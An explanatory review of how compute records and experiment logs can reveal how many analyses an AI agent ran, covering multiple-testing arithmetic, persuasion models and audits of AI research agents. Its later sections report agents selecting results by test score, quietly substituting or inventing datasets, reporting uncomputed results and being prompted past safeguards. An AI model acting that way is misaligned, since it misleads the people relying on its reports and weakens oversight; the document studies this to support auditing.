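# Compute records and experiment logs as evidence of how many trials an AI agent ran

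## Why the number of attempts decides what a result is worth

Compute records and experiment logs are evidence of how much work lies behind a research result. A compute record shows how much processor time a machine used, and an experiment log lists each run and its outcome. Both matter more now that AI agents, meaning language models that write and run code on their own, do data analysis, because an agent can try hundreds of analyses within an hour and report a single result. Economic theorists have shown that such a result stops persuading anyone once attempts cost nothing and nobody can count them, which is why there is interest in records that might make attempts countable or costly again.

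A firm might ask an agent whether a training course raised its employees' sales. The agent replies that it did, among part-time staff, with a p-value of 0.03. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the course had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when that probability is below 5%, so about one test in twenty comes out significant even where no effect exists, which is a false positive. If the agent ran only this comparison, and chose it before opening the data, a useless course would produce a result at least this good 3% of the time. If the agent ran forty independent comparisons and reported only the best, the firm would receive the same reply, but a useless course would produce a result at least this good 70% of the time.

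A trial is one run of an experiment or analysis whose result the agent could have reported. The sender runs trials and reports results, and the receiver uses the report to make a decision.

If an effect does not exist, a trial tested at the 5% significance level has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. The chance that all *n* independent trials do so is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^n. This chance passes 50% at fourteen trials.

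What this does to the receiver's belief depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand and how good the test is. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models a journal editor who sees favourable tests that a researcher has picked out. The editor should ask how likely the researcher was to find such a test somewhere in *n* attempts, under a true hypothesis and under a false one, and compare the two. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true and that a test detects a true effect 80% of the time. One reported success is then worth the following:

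| Trials run | Chance of at least one false success if there is no effect | Belief that the effect is real, after one reported success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

In the last row, the receiver is back at the one in ten she started from. Asking for more successes is of limited help while *n* stays hidden. Five false successes in five trials would occur by chance only once in 3.2 million times, but a sender who runs a hundred trials of a non-existent effect finds five or more successes 56% of the time. Sekeres proves more generally that any fixed number of favourable tests loses its evidential value as the search grows, while a requirement that grows in proportion to the search keeps it. A receiver who knows that there were a hundred trials can ask for fifty successes, which a true effect would easily produce but a non-existent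 one practically never would.

The formula assumes independence, but forty analyses of one dataset share most of their data and tend to succeed or fail together. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, therefore use the same formula with an effective number of analyses, which can be well below the number actually run. This slows the decline in what a result is worth but does not change its limit. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) considers a researcher who tests one specification after another, never publishes a failure and stops at the first success. If further search can push the chance of a false success towards certainty, a positive finding eventually leaves belief unchanged, whether or not the tests are independent.

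### How true results mislead

Repeated attempts can produce a misleading result without anyone stating a falsehood. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) gives the example of a health insurer's team that uses an AI assistant to find out whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary medical imaging. A plain before-and-after comparison shows a 3% reduction, which is not significant. Controlling for age and sex raises the figure to 5% (p = 0.08). The analyst then leaves out emergency scans, which the rule does not cover, and gets 7% (p = 0.03). Restricting the sample to continuously enrolled members gives 9% (p = 0.01), and the team reports that result. Each number is calculated correctly from real data, and a colleague would accept the reason for each step. But the p-value is calculated as if the analysis had been chosen in advance, and the team reports the most favourable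 of four.

Selective reporting means showing only favourable results, each of them true, and staying silent about the rest. It need not be intentional or involve many alternatives. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, work through a case with only two analyses, in which the agent is more likely to choose the first the better its p-value looks. When the agent reports the first analysis, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% produces a false positive 9.75% of the time. The agent might also look through the data for large differences and run a single test where it finds them. The trial count would then be one, but the p-value would still be wrong. Even an exact count of trials is therefore an imperfect measure of the search.

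Fabrication is a different fault from misleading analysis of real data, and it is easier to catch. No run produced the fabricated result, so a receiver with the code and data can rerun the analysis and fail to get it. Rerunning the insurer's final specification, by contrast, would reproduce the 9% exactly. Ashton also treats the two faults as separate mechanisms and leaves fabrication to a separate literature.

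Optional stopping is closer to selective reporting. The sender keeps adding data to a single study, checks the result as it comes in, and stops when it looks good. Gunsilius and colleagues warn of this in their own method, where an analyst could keep adding repetitions until a bound falls below the significance level. Statisticians have developed intervals that remain valid however often one looks. Kamitani and Shirakawa group such peeking with cherry-picking because both make a convincing result more likely when there is no real effect. But counting trials would not reveal optional stopping, because the sender may disclose every observation and a log of completed runs would show one entry. The receiver would still not know the stopping rule.

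### What AI agents change

Long before language models existed, researchers tried many specifications, the choices of sample, variables and model that make up an analysis. Ashton calls the AI-assisted version invisible forking, after the "garden of forking paths", the statisticians Gelman and Loken's image for choices that analysts make after seeing their data. Ashton points to three changes. A new specification takes seconds instead of hours. The assistant does not flag earlier attempts and keeps no audit trail unless the analyst builds one. And each further attempt appears in the conversation as a refinement, although statistically it is another draw. The missing trail seems the most important change here, because analysts who wrote code by hand left some trace of the search unless they made some effort not to, while those using an assistant have to create the record deliberately.

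Cost used to limit how many versions of an experiment researchers could try. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) notes that behavioural researchers have to recruit and pay human participants, but when the participants are AI models, running another version takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have published either of those findings or reported no effect.

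In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data by fitting a hundred specifications each, in ten rounds, and choosing one to report. Each agent took about fifteen minutes and cost about $1.68, less than two cents a specification. The team ran 160 agents on four research questions, so the 160 reports were chosen from about 16,000 specifications. An organisation that runs many agents on one question and keeps the best report adds a second layer of selection that can't be seen in any single agent's history.

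Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs about each question, and the agents reached different conclusions from the same data, in line with those beliefs. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and in a sample of forty, a majority of human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training passed 78%. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as much as a published article offers, and they were probably right about most of what they saw. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes an agent that set out to link vitamin D to lower depression scores and found a p-value of 0.0006. Another agent, told to find no link in the same survey, found a p-value of 0.855. Both made defensible choices. Agents can also produce misleading results without being told which conclusion to reach. Gunsilius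 and colleagues asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in data where every effect was zero, and the agents got significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

### A count or a cost

One repair is to give the receiver a count of trials that she can check without trusting the sender. The sender can still search freely, but the receiver can take the number of trials into account, giving one success in a hundred the weight in the bottom row of the table. Another repair is to make each trial cost money, which limits the search itself. A sender who gains $1,000 by persuading and pays $100 per trial will not run a thousand trials, and the receiver can work that out without seeing any record if she has a fair idea of both sums. At the prices Miao and colleagues paid, $1,000 buys nearly 60,000 specifications, so the present cost of analysis does very little to limit the search.

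The count has to be verifiable because a sender who admits to forty trials looks worse than a rival who ran forty and admits to one. On Vaccaro's proposed form for preregistration, the practice of publicly committing to a plan before collecting data, researchers report how many prompts and which models they tried while developing the experiment. This is the right information to collect, but it rests on their word. Leaving the accounting to the agent does not solve the problem either. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often correct for multiple tests without being asked, but they choose which tests to correct for after seeing the data, and the corrected results remain unreliable.

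Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, shows what a fuller record looks like. An agent searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. It could edit only one script, a fixed program scored each version, and a log recorded every attempt with its score and outcome (kept, discarded or crashed). Three searches took 661 experiments in total. The winner of each search beat a simple average of the forecasts on the data used in the search. On later data, which the agent had never had, two winners still beat the average, but the third went from an error 19% below the average's to one 9% above it. A reader who saw only that third winner, without the 201 attempts behind it, would have had little reason to doubt it. The log helps a researcher who wants to be open, but it could not show a fourth search run in another folder.

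Some methods don't require a count of attempts. Sekeres proposes that the editor pick tests at random, so that the audit's value depends on the tests she draws rather than on how many the author tried. This works only if someone has fixed the list of reasonable tests before the results are known. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random portions of the data and measure how much more often it picks the reported analysis when that analysis looks good. Their correction assumes that the agent describes its own work accurately and that the original prompt is fixed, so it doesn't account for a person rewriting the prompt until they liked the answer.

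### The tools for keeping a record

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a quite different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A researcher who publishes a log's hash therefore cannot later swap the log without being found out.

A hash chain extends this to a growing list. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing or deleting an old entry breaks the links that follow. Anyone who kept the latest hash can detect the change, which makes the record tamper-evident. Git, the version-control program that stored each of Shin's candidate scripts, links its saved versions this way. The protection depends on somebody else having the latest hash, because a sender who has shown it to nobody can rebuild the whole chain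 without the unwelcome entries.

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a secret key. The holder computes the signature with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly this file. A valid signature establishes who vouched for the file but not whether its contents are true or complete, so it matters whether the experimenter or an outsider holds the key.

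A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. Each agent that Gunsilius and colleagues tested worked under such restrictions, with its own folder and command line and no view of the other agents. Sandboxes are useful for counting trials because the code has to run somewhere, and a party other than the agent can own and monitor that environment.

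A compute meter records the total processor time a job uses, or the total hours it spends on the specialised chips that run AI models, but it doesn't list individual runs. The total helps in estimating the number of trials only if each trial uses a noticeable share of the computing, and a statistical trial can use almost none. In some of the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as to execute the code for it. At that ratio, a thousand more runs of the code would add less than 1% to the total.

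## A model of hidden trials: what happens when experiments cost nothing

A receiver who cannot see how many trials a sender ran can sometimes work out how many were worth running, if she knows what a trial costs and what the sender stands to gain. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) examines how much she can learn this way. In one example, a girl who wants to go to a party tells her parents that Ann and Susan have their parents' permission to go. Her parents can check this, and it is some evidence that the party is safe, but they have to wonder how many other friends she asked first.

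In the model, a claim is true or false with equal probability, and neither the sender nor the receiver knows which. Each trial costs the sender c and gives the right answer with probability p, which is between one half and one. A trial therefore favours a true claim with probability p and a false one with probability 1 − p. The sender gains U if the receiver accepts the claim, whether or not it is true. The receiver wants to accept only if the probability that the claim is true reaches some threshold above one half.

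The sender runs his trials in private and looks at each result before deciding whether to run another. He can leave results out but cannot forge them, and he cannot prove that he did not run a particular trial. The receiver does not see the failures or the number of trials, and she cannot infer that number from the time he took.

She accepts if he shows her at least n* favourable results, a number that Felgenhauer and Schulte call the standard of evidence. She could use a more complicated rule, such as also asking for some unfavourable results, but they prove that neither party loses anything if she uses the simple one. They then look for equilibria, in which neither party would gain by behaving differently given what the other does. In one equilibrium, she never accepts and he never tests. The interesting equilibria are those in which she sometimes accepts, which they call persuasion equilibria.

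### When the sender gives up

After each trial, the sender updates his belief that the claim is true, which depends only on the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones. He runs another trial if the chance of eventually persuading the receiver is worth the expected cost. An unfavourable result makes the claim less likely to be true, and so makes the next favourable result less likely. A favourable result makes another more likely and leaves him with one fewer to find. So for any number of favourable results, there is a number of unfavourable ones at which he stops, though that number can be infinite.

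A sender who never gives up will eventually meet any standard, whether his claim is true or false, because even a false claim sometimes produces a favourable result. A receiver who knows this learns nothing when he meets the standard, so her belief stays at one half. If the sender sometimes gives up, he does so more often when the claim is false, because false claims produce more failures. Meeting the standard is then evidence that the claim is true.

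A sender who is certain that the claim is false needs 1/(1 − p) trials on average for each favourable result, and so n*/(1 − p) trials to meet the standard. If those trials cost no more than U, he carries on even in this worst case, and he certainly carries on when he is less pessimistic. So a standard carries no information if

n* ≤ (1 − p)U/c.

Above this bound, a long enough run of failures at the start makes him quit.

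The receiver also has to avoid asking for so much that he never starts. At the outset he thinks truth and falsity equally likely, so a favourable result takes him ½(1/p + 1/(1 − p)) trials on average, which simplifies to 1/(2p(1 − p)). Searching until he meets the standard is then worth the expected cost if

n* ≤ 2p(1 − p)U/c.

This is enough to make him start, but he may also start at higher standards, because he can quit if the early results are bad.

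Since p is more than one half, the second bound is higher than the first. With a standard between the two, the sender starts but sometimes gives up, so meeting it raises the receiver's belief above one half, though not necessarily as far as her threshold. A higher standard gives her a stronger belief when he meets it, but he meets it less often. If trials are only slightly better than a coin toss, there may be no workable standard, because each one either lets him search without limit or stops him from starting.

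Both bounds are proportional to the stake-to-cost ratio, U/c. The same results are therefore less persuasive from a sender who has more to gain. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group can be more convincing than a large firm with identical evidence.

### The example with p = 7/8

Suppose that a trial is right seven times in eight and that the receiver accepts on one favourable result. If the first trial fails, the sender's belief in the claim falls to 1/8, and a second trial would succeed with probability 7/32. A second trial is worth running only if U/c is at least 32/7, or about 4.57. Below that ratio, the sender stops after one failure, so a favourable result can only come from the first trial, and the receiver's belief in the claim is then 0.875.

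At a slightly higher ratio, one retry is worth running but a second is not. A true claim then produces at least one favourable result in 63 cases out of 64, and a false claim in 15 out of 64. The receiver's belief is 63/78 = 21/26 ≈ 0.81. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Stake-to-cost ratio (U/c) | Most trials the sender will run | Belief after one favourable result |
|---|---|---|
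| 2 to 4.57 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4.57 to 7.14 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 7.14 to 7.86 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 7.86 to 7.98 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 8 or more | no limit | 0.5 |

He does not test when the ratio is below 2, because his first trial has only an even chance of success. At high ratios, the decline is abrupt. A receiver who thinks the ratio is 7 when it is 8 assigns a belief of 0.81 to a worthless result.

She can protect herself by asking for two favourable results. For ratios between about 3.6 and 4.57, the sender then gives up if his first trial fails, or if two failures follow an initial success. He meets this standard 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the lower one, and her belief when he does is 0.967. She prefers the higher standard here, and he prefers the lower one.

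At a ratio of 8, one favourable result is worthless, but two restore her belief to 0.875. The sender quits if his first trial fails, because finding two favourable results from there would cost too much. If it succeeds, he searches until he has a second, however long that takes. The second result carries no information because he was bound to find it, but requiring it is still useful because it makes him quit after an early failure.

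### Ten-cent trials and free ones

When trials are cheap, the same logic requires an absurd number of favourable results. Suppose the stake is $10,000, a trial costs 10 cents, and p is still 7/8. The ratio of stake to trial cost is then 100,000, and (1 − p)U/c is 12,500. A receiver who sees 12,500 favourable results has learned nothing, so she must demand more.

If she demands 12,501 results, the sender gives up only if his first six trials all fail, and her belief when he meets the standard is 0.64. If she demands 12,502, her belief is 0.80. As in the smaller example, nearly all the results serve only to make the search expensive. A sender with a true claim will spend about $1,430 producing them.

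A standard so close to the bound also fails if the stake is slightly higher than the receiver thinks. If it is really $10,100, the bound rises to 12,625 and 12,502 results carry no information. The receiver could instead demand 25,000 results, which would be informative for any stake below $20,000. The sender would still start, since he can learn almost for certain whether the claim is true from a few dozen trials, which cost a few dollars. But proving a true claim would now cost him about $2,860, and if the price of a trial fell to five cents, even 25,000 results would carry no information.

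As the price c of a trial approaches zero, the bound grows without limit. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that no persuasion equilibrium exists when c = 0 (Proposition 2(v)). If some set of favourable results could persuade the receiver, the sender would keep running trials until he had it, and he would succeed as surely with a false claim as with a true one. She would foresee this, so even those results would not change her belief, and she would not accept. A sender with free trials could find out almost for certain whether the claim is true, but he could not convince the receiver of it with favourable results alone.

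If the sender can show only a limited number of results, persuasion can fail even when trials cost money. A journal article has a page limit, for example, and a manager will read only so many tables. If the limit is N results and the stake is U, persuasion is impossible whenever the cost of a trial, c, is at or below (1 − p)U/N, because the receiver would need to see more results than the sender can show. With room for twenty results and a stake of $10,000, each trial has to cost more than $62.50 for persuasion to be possible.

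Under such a limit, a better method can be less convincing than a worse one. Suppose that a report has room for one result and that the stake is $1,000. An old method is right 80% of the time and costs $400 a trial. The sender tries it once and stops if it fails, because a second trial would bring in only $320 on average. A reader who sees a favourable result can then believe the claim with probability 0.8. A new method is right 90% of the time and costs $50 a trial. Even a sender who knew the claim was false would expect to get a favourable result for $500, so he keeps trying until he gets one, and the reader can learn nothing from it. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that such cases exist and offer them as one reason why scientists distrust new methods. They think restricting which arguments count can help by making favourable ones harder to find.

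They also suggest that cheaper computing has increased the amount of evidence economists have to provide. The appendix made up about 6% of the average paper in *Econometrica* in 1985 and 21% in 2009, while the average paper grew from 19 pages to 37. That fits the model, though papers can get longer for many other reasons.

### What a verified count restores

Adding a log to the model gives the receiver a verified count of trials, but she still sees only the results the sender chooses to show. If he shows k favourable results and the log lists T trials, the other T − k must have been unfavourable, since he had no reason to hide a favourable one. She therefore learns as much from the count as she would from a full list of results. With p = 7/8, one favourable result gives her a belief of 0.875 if the log lists one trial, 0.5 if it lists two and 0.125 if it lists three.

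She no longer needs to know the stake or the price of a trial. She doesn't need to know his stopping rule either, because the probability of a given series of results, whether the claim is true or false, doesn't depend on why he stopped. Optional stopping does distort p-values, so this is an advantage of reasoning from beliefs instead.

The log also changes what the sender does, because he now has to offset each failure with another success. In the $10,000 example, a receiver whose threshold is 0.875 or less accepts as soon as favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by one. For a true claim, this takes one and a third trials on average and costs about 13 cents. Without the log, the sender would have to spend about $1,430.

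A sender whose trials are free can still persuade a receiver when every result becomes public at once. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) models this case. The sender keeps testing until the receiver's belief in his claim reaches her threshold, or until the claim is almost certainly false. When his payoff depends mainly on winning her full approval, his chance of success is her initial belief divided by her threshold. If her initial belief is one half and her threshold is 0.875, he succeeds 57% of the time. True claims always get through eventually, and so do one in seven false ones. If the threshold is two thirds, half of all false claims get through.

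Even with a complete log, the sender still has an advantage because he decides when to stop. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, he stops as soon as the receiver is just convinced. If she can only accept or refuse, the two options are then equally good for her, and she does no better on average than if she had refused from the start. She would do better by committing in advance to a stricter rule. If she requires three more favourable results than unfavourable ones, a false claim passes only once in 343 attempts. Without such a commitment, the sender gets most of the gain from openness, and in some other models the receiver is worse off when she can observe the testing.

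A receiver who knows the maximum number of trials can sometimes do without an exact count. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, show that if the receiver knows the largest number of extra trials a sender could run, the sender can run that many uninformative trials and disclose them all, which proves that he is hiding nothing. This can fail if the receiver is unsure of the maximum.

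### What a charge restores

The other repair is to raise the cost of each trial. For a standard of n* to be informative, that cost has to exceed (1 − p)U/n*, which is proportional to the stake. For the receiver to accept on a single result with a belief of 0.875, each trial must cost between 22% and 50% of what the sender stands to gain. Below that range the sender retries after a failure, and above it he runs no trials.

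A flat charge can't do this for senders with different stakes. Suppose every trial costs $2,500. A sender with $10,000 at stake tries once and stops if he fails, as intended. For a sender with $1 million at stake, the stake is 400 times the charge, and even fifty favourable results are worthless as evidence. A sender with $4,000 at stake doesn't test at all, even if his claim is true. The charge deters the senders with the least reason to search excessively and hardly restrains those with the most. To have the same effect on all of them, it would have to grow with the stake, which the receiver may not know and the sender has an incentive to understate.

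A charge is also expensive for honest senders. The receiver can ask for a few costly results or many cheap ones, but the total has to be high enough to discourage a sender with a false claim. With p = 7/8, proving a true claim therefore costs at least about a seventh of the stake either way. In the ten-cent example, an honest sender pays $1,430, about a seventh of the $10,000 stake. Twenty results at just over $62.50 a trial would cost an honest sender the same.

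Also, someone has to detect each trial to charge for it, and they could just report the number to the receiver. So when trials are alike, a verified count is a better solution than a price. A price is useful mainly when it arises without counting, as when each trial needs a lot of computing that the sender can't get for free.

### Which assumptions matter

The argument for a count depends on all trials being equally informative. Suppose that a sender runs one trial that is right 60% of the time and succeeds, and another that is right 90% of the time and fails. He shows only the success, but the log lists two trials. A receiver who assumes the trials are equally accurate arrives at a belief of 0.5. The correct figure is 0.14, which she could work out only if she knew what each trial was. Felgenhauer (2017), in *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, considers a sender who designs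 his own experiments and a receiver who has to pay to check a design. If the designs are unrestricted, communication breaks down even when every outcome is public. A log entry is of limited use if reading the code behind it takes more effort than the decision is worth.

Letting the sender design the experiments can also reverse the finding that higher stakes make evidence less valuable. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017), the sender designs each experiment based on earlier results. The receiver gets better information when the sender experiments in private than in public, and her decisions improve as the sender's stake rises. The argument that hidden trials destroy the value of evidence is therefore strongest when the sender can only repeat a fixed kind of trial, such as a standard significance test.

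Trials must also be independent given whether the claim is true, and repeated analyses of one dataset are not. This matters most for the very high standards required when trials take few resources, because the arithmetic above would not apply to 12,501 favourable analyses of the same data.

Felgenhauer and Schulte's sender wants the receiver to accept one particular answer, but they also consider a researcher who can publish either answer if the evidence for it is good enough. He tests until he has n* results on one side, then argues for that side. With n* = 2 and p = 7/8, he needs at most three trials, and his conclusion is right with probability 0.957. Lower trial costs do no harm here because they make him more willing to start testing without changing how strong the evidence is. An agent whose operator would be equally pleased with either answer is much less of a problem than one looking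 for an effect. Such neutrality may be uncommon because, as Felgenhauer and Schulte point out, the absence of a surprising effect seldom earns a publication.

The model also assumes that the sender cannot fabricate results, but limiting trials can make fabrication more attractive. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) lets the sender fake a result at a cost and assumes that he somewhat dislikes publishing a false claim. In a numerical example, a sender who can experiment freely runs up to four trials and gives up if all of them fail, because by then the claim is very probably false. If he is allowed only one trial and it fails, he fakes a result, because the claim is still plausible enough that he wants it published. The published results then carry no information. Anyone who limits trials or makes them visible therefore also needs a way to confirm that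 the reported trials took place.

The last assumption is that the sender decides as he goes whether to run another trial. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) studies a sender who fixes the amount of research in advance, and finds that he discloses every result. The receiver can't observe how much research he did, but she can work out how much it was in his interest to do. If she concludes that he ran twenty trials and he shows her fourteen results, she assumes that the other six were unfavourable, so he gains nothing by hiding them. She therefore knows how many trials he ran without seeing a log.

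Henry finds that the sender has to do more research than he would if the receiver could observe his effort, and is worse off as a result. The extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure can reduce welfare by removing the sender's reason to do it. Henry also identifies cases in which the sender does withhold evidence, and a disclosure rule is more attractive in those cases.

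A sender working in private will find it hard to keep to a fixed amount of research. Felgenhauer notes in the paper on preregistration that the sender may reach a point where no outcome of the remaining trials could persuade the receiver, and then has no reason to run them. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, the sender is free to stop or continue after every result, so the receiver can predict the sender's plan but not how many trials the sender actually ran. Most AI agents that search for a result, including the one in Shin's forecasting searches, can also stop or continue after every result. An operator could instead fix a batch of runs in advance, but the receiver would have to be sure that the operator did not run a second batch after a disappointing first one.

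## AI research agents whose logs showed what their papers left out

Researchers can log every run an agent makes and compare the log with the finished paper to find out whether the agent selected its results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with two open-source systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to written paper without human help. Agent Laboratory works through a fixed sequence of stages, from literature review to report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments. Both have a selection step that rates the experiments and chooses which one to build on or report.

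A machine-learning project usually divides its data into three parts. The researcher fits a model to the training data, compares versions on the validation data, and uses the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version does on new examples. A researcher who tries many versions on the test data and reports the best one will get too high a score, for the same reason that the lowest of forty p-values is too low. How much too high depends on the number of versions tried and the size of the test set. Suppose that five methods are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. On a test set of 100 examples, the best of the five will score about 75% on average. On 10,000 examples it will score about 70.5%, and even the best of a thousand such methods would score only about 71.5%.

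Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the answers could not have been in either system's training data. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule either accepts or rejects. A rule combines several conditions, such as exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares. The systems had to develop a method for predicting which strings the rule accepts.

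### Choosing by test score

For the selection test, the systems had to log every trial with its plan, code and scores. From each of twenty projects, Luo and colleagues took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They made a second version of each set by inverting only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A selection step that did not use test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system chose ten times per project from each version, for a total of 200 choices per version.

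| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores inverted | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

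The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate when the scores were genuine, but chose it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It still chose the top candidate most often, and much of the shift was toward the second-ranked candidate, which now had the second-worst test score. That looks more like compromising between the measures than pursuing the test score.

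Part of the change has a more innocent explanation. A careful researcher might avoid a candidate with a good validation score and a terrible test score, because that combination suggests a fault in the code. But caution can't explain why The AI Scientist v2 moved to the bottom candidate, whose scores conflicted just as badly in the other direction. Luo and colleagues' statistical tests overstate the certainty because they treat the 200 choices as independent, although they come from only twenty projects. The shift for The AI Scientist v2 is too large for this to matter much.

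The experiment tested how the selection step chooses candidates, but did not measure how much the scores in finished papers were inflated. In ordinary projects, candidates that do well on validation data tend to do well on test data, so choosing by either score often leads to the same candidate. The bias matters most when several candidates have similar scores. Both systems date from 2025, and Luo and colleagues ran The AI Scientist v2 with o3-mini, a model from that year, as its programmer. A stronger model would not necessarily remove the fault, which arises because the software passes test scores to the selection step, but developers could remove it by withholding those scores.

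The code and logs also showed that two agents had sometimes changed the dataset, which Luo and colleagues had not been looking for. To catch systems that trained on test data, they had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of twenty runs. In those runs it had used a smaller sample or a dataset it had made up, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes failed to mention the change. Agent Laboratory also changed the dataset in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. The reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping.

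Rerunning the code exposes fabricated numbers, but it would not have caught these cases. The code created the dataset, so a rerun would give a similarly impressive score. A reader would have to notice in the code that the agent had not used the supplied data.

Some of the omissions came more from carelessness than from an attempt to flatter the results. When Luo and colleagues asked for four test datasets from a list of twenty, Agent Laboratory took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, whatever their difficulty. They also offered two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the test data so that one would look better. In all twenty runs where the instructions listed a particular one of them first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, even in the ten where it was the less favourable. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets, which made up 47% of its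 choices when the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset and 18% when they did not. A missing result is therefore weak evidence that an agent was trying to flatter its results, though it misleads the reader either way.

### Auditing with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outsider could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. An AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

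| Fault | Correct answers, paper alone | Correct answers, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Favourable choice of accuracy measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor's F1 score, which combines the share of real faults it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 0.48 with the paper alone to 0.75 with the logs and code added. With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Because it received the logs and code together, the table cannot show how much each contributed. The largest gain was in detecting test data used in training, a fault visible in the code itself.

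When given the logs and code along with the paper, the auditor caught 67% of the projects that had selected results by test score, up from 32% with the paper alone. It also wrongly flagged 27% of the clean projects, about as many as before. In practice, most projects may be clean. If one in ten selected its results this way, only 22% of the flagged projects would actually have done so, compared with 12% for an auditor with the paper alone. A flag from this auditor would therefore justify a closer look at the project, but little more.

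The auditor had the whole history but missed a third of the cases, perhaps partly because of the instructions. These were to look for a reported test score well above the training and validation scores, and to check whether the system had reported only its best run. They did not include counting the runs or estimating how much the best of that many would exceed a typical one. A program could count the runs and a statistician could then correct the score for that number, provided that somebody had decided which entries were comparable trials.

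Shah presented the work at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则*, a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report, a language model that read the paper and the full log identified integrity problems with up to about 80% accuracy. In the study itself, accuracy was 74% overall and reached 80% only for detecting test data used in training, so 74% is the safer figure to quote.

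### Agents that analyse data

Luo's two systems selected results without anyone asking them to. When agents analyse data for a user, the wording of the request affects what they do, and some refuse to search for statistically significant results. Asher, Malzahn, Paschal and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex analysed data from four published studies that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant findings and called it misconduct, according to a software description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

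Such refusals offer limited protection. Miao and colleagues summarise two earlier studies in which explicit prompting could get agents past their safeguards and make them inflate their estimates, though indicating the desired direction shifted the results only modestly. An agent that recognises a request to cheat may also still carry out a request for something interesting. Gunsilius and colleagues, as described earlier, got significant results from data without any effects by asking for a compelling finding.

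Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured how much the wording of an agent's instructions affects its conclusions. They fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate and assigned each agent one of five personas, which were short instructions describing an analyst's attitude. The two mildest personas described the hypothesis only as plausible or implausible, while the strongest openly encouraged the agent to search for specifications that supported it. Across three datasets, agents with the strongest persona declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. The difference between the two mild personas was modest.

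An AI auditor read the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and accepted 67%. It rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest persona, compared with 21% of those whose agents thought the hypothesis implausible. The transcripts were also needed because, in pilot runs, some agents had reported results they never computed and others had repeated the published finding from memory. The personas still shifted the conclusions among the accepted runs, so the auditor did not solve the problem of selection.

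Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect from beliefs alone. In their experiment, described earlier, most reports passed review, and the AI reviewer's pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The effect may be larger partly because the agents searched so much. In the logs, opposing agents had nearly identical results in the first of their ten rounds. The gap widened round by round as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which specification to report. An agent that stopped after a few analyses might have shown little bias.

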